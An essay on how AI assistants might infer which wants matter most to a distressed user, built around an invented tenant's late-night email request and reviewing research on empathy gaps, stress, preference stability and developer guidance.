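# Inferring which of a distressed person's wants matters most to them

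## The task, an example and the terms

People who are frightened, grieving or angry often want several things that they cannot all have. Inferring their priorities means working out, from what they say in that state, which of those things they would keep if they had to give up the rest. Crisis counsellors and doctors have long had to do this. AI assistants, general-purpose chat programs built on large language models, now have to do it too, because people turn to them when distressed. One in ten US adults use chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Many more use them for everyday tasks, and a request for help with one can turn out to involve a crisis.

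### The tenant

A woman lives with her daughter in a rented flat. Some weeks ago, while asking an assistant about something else, she mentioned calmly that she could not move again because her daughter had just settled at school. Late one night she opens a new conversation and writes that her landlord is evicting her and is going to keep the deposit, and that she does not know how she will get through the night. She tells the assistant, which has access to her email, to write to him, tell him exactly what he is, and send it now.

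The tenant is invented, but assistants of this kind exist. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* explains that its assistant, Claude, can send, reply to and forward messages from a user's Gmail account. By default, Claude asks for approval before each of these actions. In a setting called Auto mode, it can send without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss some risky actions. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* describes how OpenAI's ChatGPT also sends an email from the chat once the user clicks Allow. An approval button guards well against an assistant misreading an instruction, but it protects the tenant much less, because the tenant would click Allow ten seconds after giving the order, in the same state of mind.

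She has at least four wants, and the email would affect each of them differently.

| Want | Where it appears | What the furious email might do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the flat | The earlier remark about the school; the news of the eviction also implies it | Harden the landlord, and give him something to show a court |
| Get through the night | One sentence tonight | Bring an hour's relief, or an ugly reply at two in the morning |
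| Save the deposit | Half a sentence tonight | Make a friendly settlement less likely |
| Tell the landlord off | A direct instruction tonight | Satisfy it at once |

The tenant asked the assistant only for the last of these. It is also the only one the assistant could fully satisfy within a minute, and she cannot take the message back once she sends it. Refusing also has risks. She is an adult writing to her own landlord, and she may have every reason to be angry. If the assistant lectures her, she may close the window and send something worse on her own.

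### Terms

A *want* here is anything the person asks for, hopes for or tries to avoid, whether they state it or only imply it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave, separates a user's immediate desires (the specific outcome they ask for) from their final goals (the motive behind the request) and their background desiderata (the unspoken standards a good answer should meet). The tenant's immediate desire is the email. Her final goal might be to hurt the landlord, to make him back down, or just to feel less helpless, and each would call for a different email. Keeping her daughter's school out of it is probably one of her background desiderata, though she might never think to say so.

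Things a person wants to avoid belong on the list too. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI companions, uses scripted users who each have a primary want, some secondary ones and two or three "anti-goals". These are moves by the assistant that would make the user retreat, such as judging them or rushing them toward a decision. Real users have anti-goals too. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues asked 53 people why they had turned to an AI assistant during a mental health crisis, and some said they were afraid of burdening other people. If the tenant feels the same, asking her "is there a friend you could ring?" would go against a want she has not mentioned.

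A *priority ordering* ranks a person's wants by which they would keep if they had to give up others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, "A prefers X to Y", and a priority ordering combines several of these comparisons. The tenant wants to keep the flat (F), get through the night (N), save the deposit (D) and tell the landlord off (T). F ≻ T means that she would take the flat if she could have only one of the two. Four wants make six pairs, and if she has no ties and does not contradict herself, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orderings.

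An assistant rarely needs to know which of the 24 orderings is hers. The email clearly sets T against F, and T against D, so those two comparisons bear most directly on whether to send it. The other pairs may never matter. For example, sleeping tonight doesn't conflict with getting her deposit back next month.

An ordering also leaves out how much more she cares about one want than another. She could put the flat first and still sensibly send the email if it barely raised the risk of losing the flat. The ordering also leaves out what is possible. The landlord may have the law on his side, in which case she can't keep the flat and has to pursue whatever she ranks next. This is one reason for an assistant to learn more than her top want. Rank is also different from urgency. Getting through the night has to be dealt with first, even if she would rank it third, because the night comes before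 the hearing.

*Distress* covers any state of strong fear, grief, anger or pain, from acute stress up to a crisis with danger to life. Crises have their own literature. Ajmani and colleagues define a mental health crisis as a moment when psychological distress overwhelms a person's capacity to cope, often with suicidal thoughts, self-injury or trouble functioning. They chose this public-health definition over a diagnostic one because it kept to the language of the people they were surveying. The tenant is clearly in distress, but her words don't show whether she is in crisis. People write "get through the night" when they expect to lie awake, and some write it when they mean that they might not live until morning. An assistant has to find out which she means before it helps with the deposit.

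The same person can speak from a *calm state* or a *distressed state*, and may rank their wants differently in the two. How much distress changes the ranking is an empirical question with its own body of research. In the example, both the tenant's mood and her circumstances changed between her two messages. When she wrote that she could not move again, nobody was evicting her. If she now cared less about the flat, that could be panic, or it could be a reasonable response to learning what sort of landlord she has. Someone comparing a calm statement with a distressed one therefore needs to check what else changed between them.

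*Elicitation* means finding out preferences by asking questions or offering choices. *Inference* means drawing a conclusion about the priority ordering from any available evidence, including remarks the person made for another purpose, such as the tenant's remark about the school. The two usually occur together, but not always. An assistant could silently decide that the tenant cares most about the flat and refuse to send the email, which would be inference without elicitation. Or it could ask "are you sure?" and treat her "yes" as final, which would be elicitation with hardly any inference.

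Askell and Carlsmith want the model to read a request "neither too literally nor too liberally", to avoid piling up assumptions about what a user "really" wants, and to ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous. In their mild example of a user under strain, someone says their boss will fire them unless the code gets fixed. That user's request matches their interest, which may not be true in the tenant's case.

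### Three poor guesses

To save time, an assistant could skip this inference, pick one want by a simple rule and assume it matters most. The obvious candidates are the want the person voiced last, the one they voiced most forcefully and the one they raised first, and there is some reason to choose each.

The latest want is the most tempting one to choose, because in ordinary use it is usually right. Someone who asks for a blue heading and then for a green one wants green. AI companies have written this convention into their rules. The core of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, is a framework for deciding which instructions should apply. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls this framework the Chain of Command. A commentary, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, explains that among instructions of equal authority, explicit ones take precedence over implicit ones, and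 then later ones over earlier ones. Under that order, the tenant's email would take precedence because it is both explicit and later.

But the convention is for instructions that replace one another, as green replaces blue. When the tenant writes "Send it now", she adds another want without taking back "I can't move again", which was never an instruction in the first place. What she said last also depends a good deal on when she stopped typing, and a person whose thoughts are racing may stop at any point. If she had written one more line, about the deposit, the rule would have produced a different answer.

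Going by the loudest want means treating capitals, swearing, repetition and exclamation marks as signs of importance. Mostly, they show how a person feels about the subject of the sentence, and people write more loudly about some subjects than others. They are usually loud when they complain about a landlord, for example, but a mother can write in eight flat words that her daughter has settled at school, even if that is the thing she would give up last.

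Text makes the problem worse. For *Reaching Young People Through Texting-Based Crisis Counseling*, Nesmith (2018) interviewed the two counselling supervisors of a Minnesota text line. One said that new staff read emphasis into the typed words and had to unlearn this, because counsellors cannot hear inflection on a screen and should give a word extra weight only if the texter has capitalised it. Language models may make a similar mistake, since *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) lists anchoring on a striking phrase among the patterns in models' explanations of their distress ratings.

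Some people lead with what is on their mind, which is the case for choosing the first-mentioned want. Others lead with whatever is easiest to say, and texters on crisis lines sometimes open with a lesser problem and raise the serious one much later. The rule's answer can also depend on where the counting starts. Counting from the earlier conversation, the tenant's first want is to stay in the flat. Counting from the first line of tonight's, it is still the flat if the news of the eviction counts as a want, and the deposit if it does not. Even if the flat is what she cares about most, the rule would have found the right answer by luck, because it would have picked the deposit if that had happened to come up first a month ago.

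All three rules rely on position or volume. A priority ordering consists of comparisons between wants, and none of the rules involves making them.

### What an assistant has to go on

The assistant works mostly from text. Some assistants accept speech, but the tenant types, so the assistant can't hear her voice or see her face or the room. It may not know her local time. Her spelling and the length of her messages carry a little information, but a run of typing errors could equally come from panic, a cracked screen or a bus ride.

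The assistant may also have information from the user's past. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes how it can draw on earlier chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. So it might have the remark about the school, and perhaps the tenancy agreement and a year of correspondence with the landlord. It might also have none of this, since OpenAI notes that memory does not keep every detail and that users can switch it off. Or it might have only a note that the user has a daughter at school, without the important part about not being able to move.

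OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a separate provision for danger, in place since May 2026. It states that context "can matter as much as a single message" and introduces short factual notes, which a specially trained model writes and the system keeps for a limited time. The notes cover signs of suicide, self-harm and harm to others. The tenant's remark about a school and a flat would not qualify, though it may be the most useful information for answering her question.

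Counsellors on a crisis text line are the nearest human counterpart to an assistant, because they can't hear the person. One of Nesmith's supervisors listed what a caller on the telephone gives away without meaning to: background noise, tone, whether they are crying or pacing, and whether they are indoors. Text counsellors have to ask outright about these things.

A crisis counsellor's job still differs from a chat assistant's. Crisis intervention, as Nesmith describes it, aims to assess, de-escalate, agree a safety plan, support the person and refer them on, and people who text a crisis line have at least some idea that they will get this. The tenant asked for an email and may resent being counselled. A counsellor can also follow up when someone stops replying. In one of Nesmith's transcripts, after ten minutes without an answer, the counsellor asks whether the texter is still there. A chat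 assistant ordinarily replies only when the user writes something, so if the tenant stops typing, it cannot check whether she has fallen asleep, opened her own mail program or harmed herself.

In other respects the assistant is better placed than a crisis counsellor. Crisis lines are anonymous, and two-thirds of the texters in Nesmith's sample did not give their age, so the counsellor usually knows nothing about the person's history. An assistant may have months of records of the person's ordinary life, including wants they expressed when nothing was wrong. It can also do what the person asks, which a counsellor generally cannot, so its guess about their priorities can have consequences before anyone has checked it.

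### Where the methods come from

No single discipline covers the whole task. Preference elicitation, which belongs mainly to computer science and economics, provides methods for choosing questions and using the answers to model what someone prefers, usually so that a program can recommend something to them. Crisis communication, which includes the practice of hotline counsellors and clinicians and the research on it, covers how to talk to people in distress and learn from them what is wrong. Tests of language models show how current assistants respond to such people. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side. It scored each model's replies against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for that conversation.

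## How distress changes what people say they want

Distress could have changed what the tenant wanted, so that for one night she really would give up the flat to hurt the landlord, or it could have changed only which of her wants she put into words. Most research bears on the first possibility, because it asks people in different states what they would choose. The second comes up mainly in interviews. In *Patient readiness for shared decision making about treatment*, Keij, Stiggelbout and Pieterse (2024) interviewed seven cancer patients, six of them three times, as they made treatment decisions. One said the diagnosis had left her numb, and that in such a state "you may not always ask the right questions". Another described patients so paralysed that they think "whatever, it just has to be done". Someone in that state can agree to a treatment without preferring it.

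### The hot-cold empathy gap

The economist George Loewenstein calls states such as hunger, pain, craving, fear and anger "hot", and their absence "cold". People in one state tend to misjudge what they would want in the other, which is known as the *hot-cold empathy gap*. Calm people underestimate how much a hot state will change them. People in a hot state underestimate how much it is already affecting them, so they expect their present preferences to last.

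*Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) reviews the main experiments. In one, researchers stopped people at a campus gym and randomly chose whether to question them before or after at least 20 minutes of hard exercise. Everyone read about three hikers lost without food or water, and said whether hunger or thirst would bother them more in the hikers' place. Of those questioned before exercise, 61% said thirst, compared with 92% of those questioned afterwards. Both groups read about the same situation, so the readers' own thirst must account for most of the difference.

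Craving has a similar effect. The glossary entry *Hot-cold empathy gap* describes an experiment in which smokers who were not craving a cigarette underpredicted how much they would value one at a later session. Heroin addicts who had just received their maintenance dose valued an extra dose less than addicts still waiting for theirs, even though the extra dose was five days away for both groups.

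Van Boven and colleagues attribute the empathy gap to the many things emotion changes at once. It directs attention, makes its object seem closer, affects how people interpret ambiguous events and inclines them toward particular actions. Anger, for instance, makes people surer of their conclusions and readier to act, usually against whoever angered them. People have little insight into these effects as they happen. In *Hot-cold empathy gaps and the grounds of authenticity*, Helton and Register attribute the gap to people projecting their current state onto the situation they are trying to imagine.

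The important question for the tenant is whether she can predict from a hot state tonight what she will want in a cold state on Thursday. Van Boven and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated this hot-to-cold direction less often. Their examples include hungry people who expect chocolate cake to tempt them even after a large meal, a situation very different from facing eviction. Most of the experiments also concern how much people value one thing, such as water or a cigarette, rather than how they rank several. The experiments do show that a calm reader is a poor judge too. In the gym study, people who had not yet exercised underrated how much thirst would trouble the hikers, and someone who reads the tenant's message at a desk the next morning may underrate her fear in the same way.

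### Before, during and after labour

Christensen-Szalanski (1984), in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, asked a small group of women how they weighed avoiding pain against avoiding anaesthesia in childbirth. He asked them about a month beforehand, in early labour, in active labour and about a month after the birth. Before and during early labour, the women leaned toward avoiding anaesthesia. In active labour they shifted toward avoiding pain, and about a month after the birth they had shifted back.

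The same women answered each time, so differences between calm people and distressed people cannot explain the shift. After labour, the women returned to their earlier preference. If labour had only taught them how bad the pain was, they should have gone on preferring relief. But their memory of the pain may have faded, and by then they no longer had to make the choice. The study shows that the order of a person's preferences can reverse during pain and reverse back afterwards, but it does not settle which order a doctor should have followed.

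### Illness and the want that comes first

In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, Etkind, Lovell and colleagues (2020) recruited frail people aged 65 or over in South London who had recently needed urgent care. Eighty-two of them, with a median age of 84, completed the first questionnaire, and the researchers followed up after 12 and 24 weeks. Each time, participants rated the importance of six aims of care from 0 to 4, then named the most important one. The aims were to live longer, improve their quality of life, stay independent, be comfortable, support those close to them and stay out of hospital.

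Five of the six stayed important to most participants. At each interview, 68% to 89% rated each of the five as important, and at least 80% changed their rating of each by no more than a point over the whole study. Living longer was the exception. Between 32% and 43% rated it as important, and only 61% gave it a stable rating.

The top choice was far less steady. Among people who answered at least twice, 82% changed it at least once. It changed at 66% of opportunities, compared with about 83% if people had picked one of six aims at random. So the answer to "which matters most?" carried some information, but not much.

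Part of the contrast comes from the scoring. A rating could shift by a point and still count as stable, while any new top choice counted as a change, even if the person valued the two aims almost equally. Etkind and colleagues found in interviews that participants often struggled to pick one aim. They had no evidence on how consistently the same person would answer twice within a short time, and they did not measure distress, so the 82% cannot be read as an effect of distress. It is closer to a baseline, since even someone who is not in a crisis may name a different top want three months later. One participant did describe distress overriding a firm want. She wished to stay out of hospital, but had once been in so much pain that she thought, "Do what you like."

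Ditto and colleagues interviewed 401 people over 65 once a year, and interviewed 88 of them again about two weeks after a hospital stay. These 88 wanted life-sustaining treatment less than they had before the stay, but several months later they wanted it almost as much as before. *Older patients and intensive care* (Rosada, Ferizaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that in that study, 43% of those who had wanted treatment switched to refusing it just after the stay, then moved back toward accepting it, whereas 87% of those who had refused it kept refusing throughout. A hospital stay brings weakness and fresh memories of treatment as well as distress, so the study cannot show how much of the change was due to distress. But because the patients' wishes moved back toward what they had been, it is unlikely that they had permanently changed their minds.

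Rosada and colleagues asked 161 inpatients on a geriatric ward, with a mean age of 82, whether they would accept ventilation, resuscitation, tube feeding, dialysis and intensive care. They combined a depression questionnaire with a question about suicidal thoughts to make an index of affective distress. Patients who scored one standard deviation higher on this index had about 67% lower odds of accepting treatment. For example, if one patient had a 75% chance of accepting, a similar patient who scored one standard deviation higher would have a chance of about 50%. The same model accounted for heavier illness and poorer functioning, each of which was associated with about 40% lower odds.

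The patients answered only once, so the study cannot show that distress caused the refusals. Their average depression score was in the normal range, and the index measured low mood, not panic or fury like the tenant's. More than a third of the patients had never thought about such treatment before, so distress could hardly have displaced a settled preference in them. Rosada and colleagues recommend asking again once mood has improved, which would help whether distress had displaced a preference or the patient had yet to form one.

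### Acute stress in the laboratory

Laboratory researchers can decide who becomes stressed. They have some volunteers hold a hand in icy water, or give a speech and do arithmetic in front of judges, then compare their choices with those of volunteers who did an easier task.

If stress made people favour whatever is available now, that would explain why the tenant wants the email tonight and seems to forget the flat. Psychologists measure this tendency as *delay discounting*, the rate at which a reward loses value with delay. A common formula is SV = A / (1 + kD), where SV is the reward's value to the person now, A is its amount, D is the delay and k is the person's discount rate. If the delay is in months and k = 1, €40 in a month is worth €20 today. A more impatient person has a higher k and would accept less than €20 now instead of the €40.

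*No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) pooled 11 experiments with 1,097 participants. The average effect was −0.18 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.57 to 0.20), where a negative number means more impatience under stress. Without one outlying study, the effect shrank to −0.03 (−0.17 to 0.11). An earlier meta-analysis by Fields and colleagues had found a moderate to large link between stress and impatience. But most of its studies had not induced stress experimentally, and many relied on questionnaires about stress in people's lives. People with hard lives may be impatient for other reasons, such as a low income.

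This is good evidence against a general rule that stress makes people take the nearest reward. It is weaker evidence about the tenant, because the volunteers were mostly healthy people with average ages between 19 and 28, choosing between sums of money that had nothing to do with the icy water. Forbes and colleagues suggest that stress might have a stronger effect when its source and the choice are related, but they found no studies that tested this. Labour pain and pain relief are related in this way, and so are the tenant's anger and an email to the man who caused it.

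Studies disagree about how stress affects risk-taking. According to *Enhanced Risky Choice in Male Rats Elicited by the Acute Pharmacological Stressor*, Starcke and Brand's meta-analysis of 1,829 people found more risk-taking under acute stress. In the brain-imaging experiment *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, participants took fewer risks after stress. *How virtual urban green spaces influence stress and risk-taking* cites other studies in which stress affected risk-taking only in men, only in people with social anxiety, or not at all. An assistant therefore can't assume that a distressed person is being either reckless or overcautious.

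A 2016 meta-analysis, *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, found that stress impaired working memory (holding several things in mind at once) and cognitive flexibility (switching between them). The tenant needs both to compare her four wants, so if she never mentions her daughter's school tonight, she may simply have lost sight of it.

### Wanting to live and wanting to die

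A person in a suicidal crisis often strongly wants two opposite things at once. This is called *ambivalence*, and it differs from changing one's mind. In the 1970s, Maria Kovacs and Aaron Beck separately assessed the wish to live and the wish to die in people who had attempted suicide, and found that many had both.

Rating the wish to live and the wish to die separately preserves a difference that a single scale would lose. Suppose an interviewer scores each wish from 0 to 2. Someone who strongly wishes both to live and to die scores 2 on each, and someone who feels little of either scores 0 on each. A single scale from "wants to die" to "wants to live" would place both in the middle, although the first person is intensely conflicted and the second may be numb.

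If the tenant wrote that she wanted to die and then asked how to get her deposit back, the question would suggest that part of her expected to need the money. Her wish to die would be no less serious, and an assistant that dismissed it as a passing mood would be making a potentially fatal mistake.

It is hard to say how long such a crisis lasts. Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues interviewed 82 patients after a suicide attempt, and nearly half recalled ten minutes or less between first thinking of that attempt and making it. A crisis can therefore turn into action within minutes, at least as people remember it. We can't infer from this how soon the danger passes, because some people live with suicidal thoughts for months and their distress rises and falls within that time. Waiting doesn't always calm people facing other decisions either. One cancer patient told Keij and colleagues that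 three weeks of uncertainty and fear had made deciding harder.

### Change within one conversation

A distressed person's language can change during a conversation. Mazzer, Curll and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia's Online Chat Service*, analysed 6,618 chats with a national crisis line. They divided each chat into thirds and counted how often the help-seeker used words from a list that crisis workers had helped compile. Words for distress, such as "hard", "bad" and "down", fell from an average of 3.64 in the first third to 2.73 in the second and 1.70 in the last, a large drop by the usual standards (d = 0.79). Words associated with suicidality fell from 1.93 to 1.08 (d = 0.49), mostly in the final third.

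Counting words is a crude way to measure a state of mind. The suicidality list included "safe", so the method would count "I feel safe now" as a sign of suicidality. People may also write shorter messages near the end of a chat, which would lower the counts even if they felt no better. That can't explain the whole drop, because a separate measure of suffering that adjusted for how much people wrote also fell (d = 0.49). Without a comparison group, the study can't show that the counsellors caused the change, and some people may have moved on to practical matters.

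Mazzer and colleagues tracked words about feelings, not wants, so their study cannot show whether people's priorities changed as their language did. But it does give a reason not to treat a whole conversation as one statement made in one state. The tenant may be in quite different states when she writes her first message and when she writes again forty minutes later. Some people also get worse as they talk, which an average can hide.

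### Whether distress can reveal what matters

Some people would argue instead that calm people say what is polite or convenient, and that only fear or pain makes them show what they really care about. The tenant may have hated her landlord for years and been too careful to say so.

The empathy gap gives this view some support, because it also distorts calm judgement. A woman who turns down anaesthesia a month before labour is predicting pain she does not yet feel, and she may be wrong. Distress can also come with new information. In the study by Etkind and colleagues, preferences usually changed when people's understanding of their health changed. One woman lowered her rating of independence from 4 to 2 after she realised she could no longer cope alone. Anyone who dismissed her later answer because illness had upset her would have missed what she had learned.

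Experiments on how stressed people treat others give mixed support to the stronger claim that stress exposes character. Forbes, Aydogan and colleagues (2024), in *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour*, found that people under stress put less effort into helping others. Selfish participants became more selfish, but more generous ones did not, which fits the idea that stress brings out an existing disposition. However, the review *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* describes an experiment in which young men became more trusting and shared more after a stressful task. If stress sometimes makes people kinder and sometimes more selfish, then selfishness under stress is weak evidence of someone's real character.

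A better test is whether the want lasts after the distress passes. The women's preference for pain relief mostly did not, and neither did the refusals of patients who had wanted treatment before their hospital stay. The woman who gave up on independence had a reason that would still hold once she calmed down. The tenant might have one too. If she is angry because she has just learned that the landlord lied about needing the flat for his son, she may still want to confront him when Thursday comes, because the lie will still be a fact. If she is angry mainly because it is one in the morning and she is terrified, the wish is more likely to fade.

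### How far to discount a distressed statement

Nobody has measured how much less to trust a ranking that someone gives in distress. To do so, researchers would have to ask the same people to rank the same everyday wants in a crisis and again when calm. They would also have to ask people who stayed calm throughout, to see how often rankings change anyway. The 43% of patients who switched to refusing treatment can't stand in for this measurement, because they were older people choosing about resuscitation and feeding tubes after a hospital stay. Nobody knows whether the share would be twice or half as large among frightened tenants. A program that needs a number for how reliable a statement is will have to start from an assumption and correct it with data.

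The evidence supports discounting some parts of a statement more than others. The tenant almost certainly wants to tell the landlord off, and Etkind and colleagues' results suggest that whether something matters to a person is fairly stable. It is much less certain that she wants this more than the flat, since she has not said so and even calm people often change which want they put first. The doubt should grow when acting on the want would relieve what she is feeling, as sending the email would. Her silence about the school is even weaker evidence of her priorities, because stress makes it harder to keep everything in mind. An assistant should still take any sign that she might not live through the night at face value, however upset she is.

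## Deciding which of a person's orderings to serve

An assistant could know how the tenant ranks her wants tonight and how she will rank them on Thursday, and still not know which ranking to act on. That depends on which of her judgements should count when they conflict, and learning more about her mood can't answer that question.

### Four possible targets

An assistant helping a distressed tenant could serve what she wants now, her settled preference, what she would want if she were calm and informed, or what she will endorse afterwards. Suppose that tonight she really would give up her flat to send her landlord an angry email, but on an ordinary day she would keep the flat. Whether to send the email then depends on which of these preferences the assistant serves and on facts she may not know.

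| Situation | What she wants now | Settled preference | Calm and informed | Endorsed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The email would make the landlord dig in, as seems likely | Send | Don't send | Don't send | Don't send |
| By luck, the email would frighten him into backing down | Send | Don't send | Don't send, because the odds were bad | Send |
| A court has already ordered her out, and she has not opened the letter | Send | Don't send, to protect a flat she has already lost | Send, unless the deposit matters more to her | Probably the same |

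One great advantage of serving *what she wants now* is that the assistant can ask her. She also knows the landlord, whom the assistant has never met. But her message doesn't rank her wants, so an assistant that simply obeyed would be serving her latest instruction, which may not match even her present ordering. And if the assistant did learn her present ordering and act on it, that ordering might still change before she goes to the hearing next month.

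A *settled preference* is one she holds across time and mood, and it usually fits with other parts of her life, such as her daughter's school. One calm remark is weak evidence of a settled preference, because she would have to feel the same way on bad days. Settled preferences also go out of date, and she formed hers before the eviction.

*What she would want if calm and informed* comes from the philosopher Richard Brandt. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive the person picturing the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly. Ayala, Castillo and Pariseau‐Legault (2026), in *Navigating Conflicts of Duty in Contexts of Compassionate Care*, apply his idea to nursing. They imagine a man who has just learned that his cancer is incurable, and who fears death, money trouble and becoming a burden to his family. Following Brandt, they give moral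 weight to what he would prefer with good information and support, since panic or shock may be shaping what he says. They argue that a nurse who sits with him, listens and explains how staff will control his pain helps him form those preferences. If they are right, she does not have to guess them from a distance, because some of her ordinary care brings him closer to having them. However, they did not test whether patients' preferences change in this way.

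A careless version of this target would lead an assistant to ignore the tenant's want for help getting through the night, because she would not need that help if she were calm. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton avoids this mistake by asking what a fully informed version of a person would want for that person as they actually are. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves milk, without realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Likewise, a calm and informed tenant would want tonight's tenant to have some comfort, and perhaps a draft of the email that she can swear at.

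Nobody can observe this ordering directly, so it is easy to fill it in with one's own opinions. A cautious assistant, for example, will tend to assume that every calm person is cautious.

*What she will endorse afterwards* is easier to check, because someone can ask her on Thursday. But as the table shows, her answer may depend on luck. If the landlord backs down, she will be glad she sent the email, even though it was a bad risk at the time. The assistant could also influence her answer by persuading her afterwards that it had done the right thing.

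In 1975, the psychiatrist Alan Stone argued that one justification for compulsory treatment would be the expectation that patients would later be grateful, which became known as the "thank-you theory". Stefan Priebe and colleagues (2009) followed up involuntary patients from English hospitals and found that only 40% thought a year later that their admission had been justified. A helper who overrides someone's wishes therefore can't assume that the person will later agree with the decision.

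The calm and informed ordering is the most defensible target of the four. It corrects for tonight's panic without ignoring what the tenant has learned tonight, and it does not depend on how the landlord happens to react. But an assistant can easily be wrong about it, so it needs some check from her.

### Whether there is an ordering to find

All four targets assume that she has an ordering, or would have one, before anyone asks about it. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave a reason to doubt this in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two are worth almost the same on average:

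- Safer bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95
- Riskier bet: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

Participants chose between the bets in each pair and separately put a price on every bet. Of 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. A person with a fixed ordering would rank the two bets the same way both times. The usual explanation is that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws it to the chance of winning.

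Slovic later called such preferences *constructed*, meaning that people form them while answering. Fortune (2021) made the same point about shopping. Few people know how much extra they would pay for a slightly more attractive toaster until they are about to buy one, so there is no preference for a program to predict beforehand.

The tenant might rank the flat first if asked about her daughter, but give a different ranking if asked what the landlord deserves. If she had no ranking before, neither answer misreports it. Brandt's test has the same problem, because she has to learn the facts in some order, and she may settle on a different ranking if she hears about the court first and the school last.

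One reply is that values stay stable while goals and means shift. Perhaps the tenant values her daughter's security. Keeping this flat is a goal that serves that value, and staying on civil terms with the landlord is a means to the goal. If the court orders her out, she will need a new goal, such as another flat near the school, but she will still care about her daughter. In *Value Elicitation* (1991), Baruch Fischhoff took a related position, that people often have stable views on some parts of an issue and none on others. This falls between the view that people have ready answers to any question about their values and the view that they have only a few basic values and must work out the rest when asked.

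The older patients whom Etkind and colleagues followed fit this account fairly well, since they kept rating the same aims as important while changing which one they put first. But the reply doesn't show that a person's whole ordering is already settled. The tenant may also value standing up for herself, and that could be just as stable as her concern for her daughter. If the two have never conflicted before, she may have to work out tonight which comes first.

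The assistant is probably finding out part of how she ranks her wants and helping her form the rest. It shares responsibility for the part it helps form. It could steer her toward almost any answer by choosing which want to mention last, and she might never notice.

### Choosing in advance which self to obey

Some people with recurring mental illness decide in advance which of their conflicting wishes clinicians should follow. While well, they write a *self-binding directive*, which sets out what clinicians should do if a future episode leads the person to refuse treatment. For example, someone with bipolar disorder might list the early signs of mania, such as sleeping three hours a night and giving away money, and ask to be admitted to hospital when those signs appear, even if they object at the time. People also call these documents Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie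 him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. Dutch law has provided for them since 2008.

Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) asked people in the UK who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder what they thought of such directives. Of the 565 who answered in their own words, 463 (82%) were in favour, 65 (12%) were against and 37 (7%) were ambivalent. Among those in favour, 89% said their main reason was that their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. Opponents raised practical problems, ethical objections and possible breaches of human rights.

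These figures describe people who chose to take an online survey and write a comment, so support may be lower among others with the condition. Most respondents were also presumably fairly well when they answered, so the survey mainly records what people think about self-binding when they are well. A person in the middle of an episode might say that the episode is when they see clearly, and the survey leaves open the hardest question, which is whose view to follow when the two conflict.

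One objection to advance directives is that a person does not clearly have authority over their later self merely because they spoke first. Defenders reply that the earlier self has lived through past episodes and their aftermath. The directive also draws its authority from the person's own experience, whereas a doctor who overrides a patient without a directive has only the doctor's judgement. The committee that monitors the UN disability convention urged states in a 2014 comment to respect a disabled person's "will and preferences". Both sides can appeal to that phrase, because the directive and the later refusal both express the person's will.

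There are also practical objections. Someone must decide whether the episode has begun, and may get it wrong. A relative or doctor may have pressured the person to sign. The person may also have a good reason to refuse that they did not foresee when they signed, such as a new and serious side effect.

The tenant has no directive, and probably no earlier eviction to learn from. But on a calm day she could have made a modest version of one by telling the assistant, "If I ever ask you to send something angry at night, make me wait until morning." That would be much better evidence than an inference from her remark about the school, since she would have foreseen the conflict and said what to do about it. It would also fit badly with a rule that later instructions replace earlier ones, because a self-binding instruction is meant to stop a particular later instruction from taking effect.

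### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish guidance that bears on which of a person's orderings to serve. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that Anthropic uses the constitution in training, so its wording helps shape how Claude behaves, though Claude may not always live up to it.

Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to attend to a user's autonomy and wellbeing, as well as their immediate desires, final goals and background desiderata. *Autonomy* means the user's right to decide matters within their own life. If someone wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can say so but should then try to do it their way. Attending to *wellbeing* means giving weight to the user's long-term flourishing. With the user whose boss will fire them, for example, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to mention it.

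Wellbeing doesn't correspond exactly to any of the four targets. Someone calm and informed could still prefer to ruin their health finishing a novel. Askell and Carlsmith ask for care that is not paternalistic, and they warn about guessing what a user "really" wants. They come closest to Brandt when they accept the kinds of reliance on Claude that a person would "endorse on reflection."

Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to be open about any way in which it holds back its help. It may therefore offer the tenant a milder email than she asked for only if it tells her that the email is milder.

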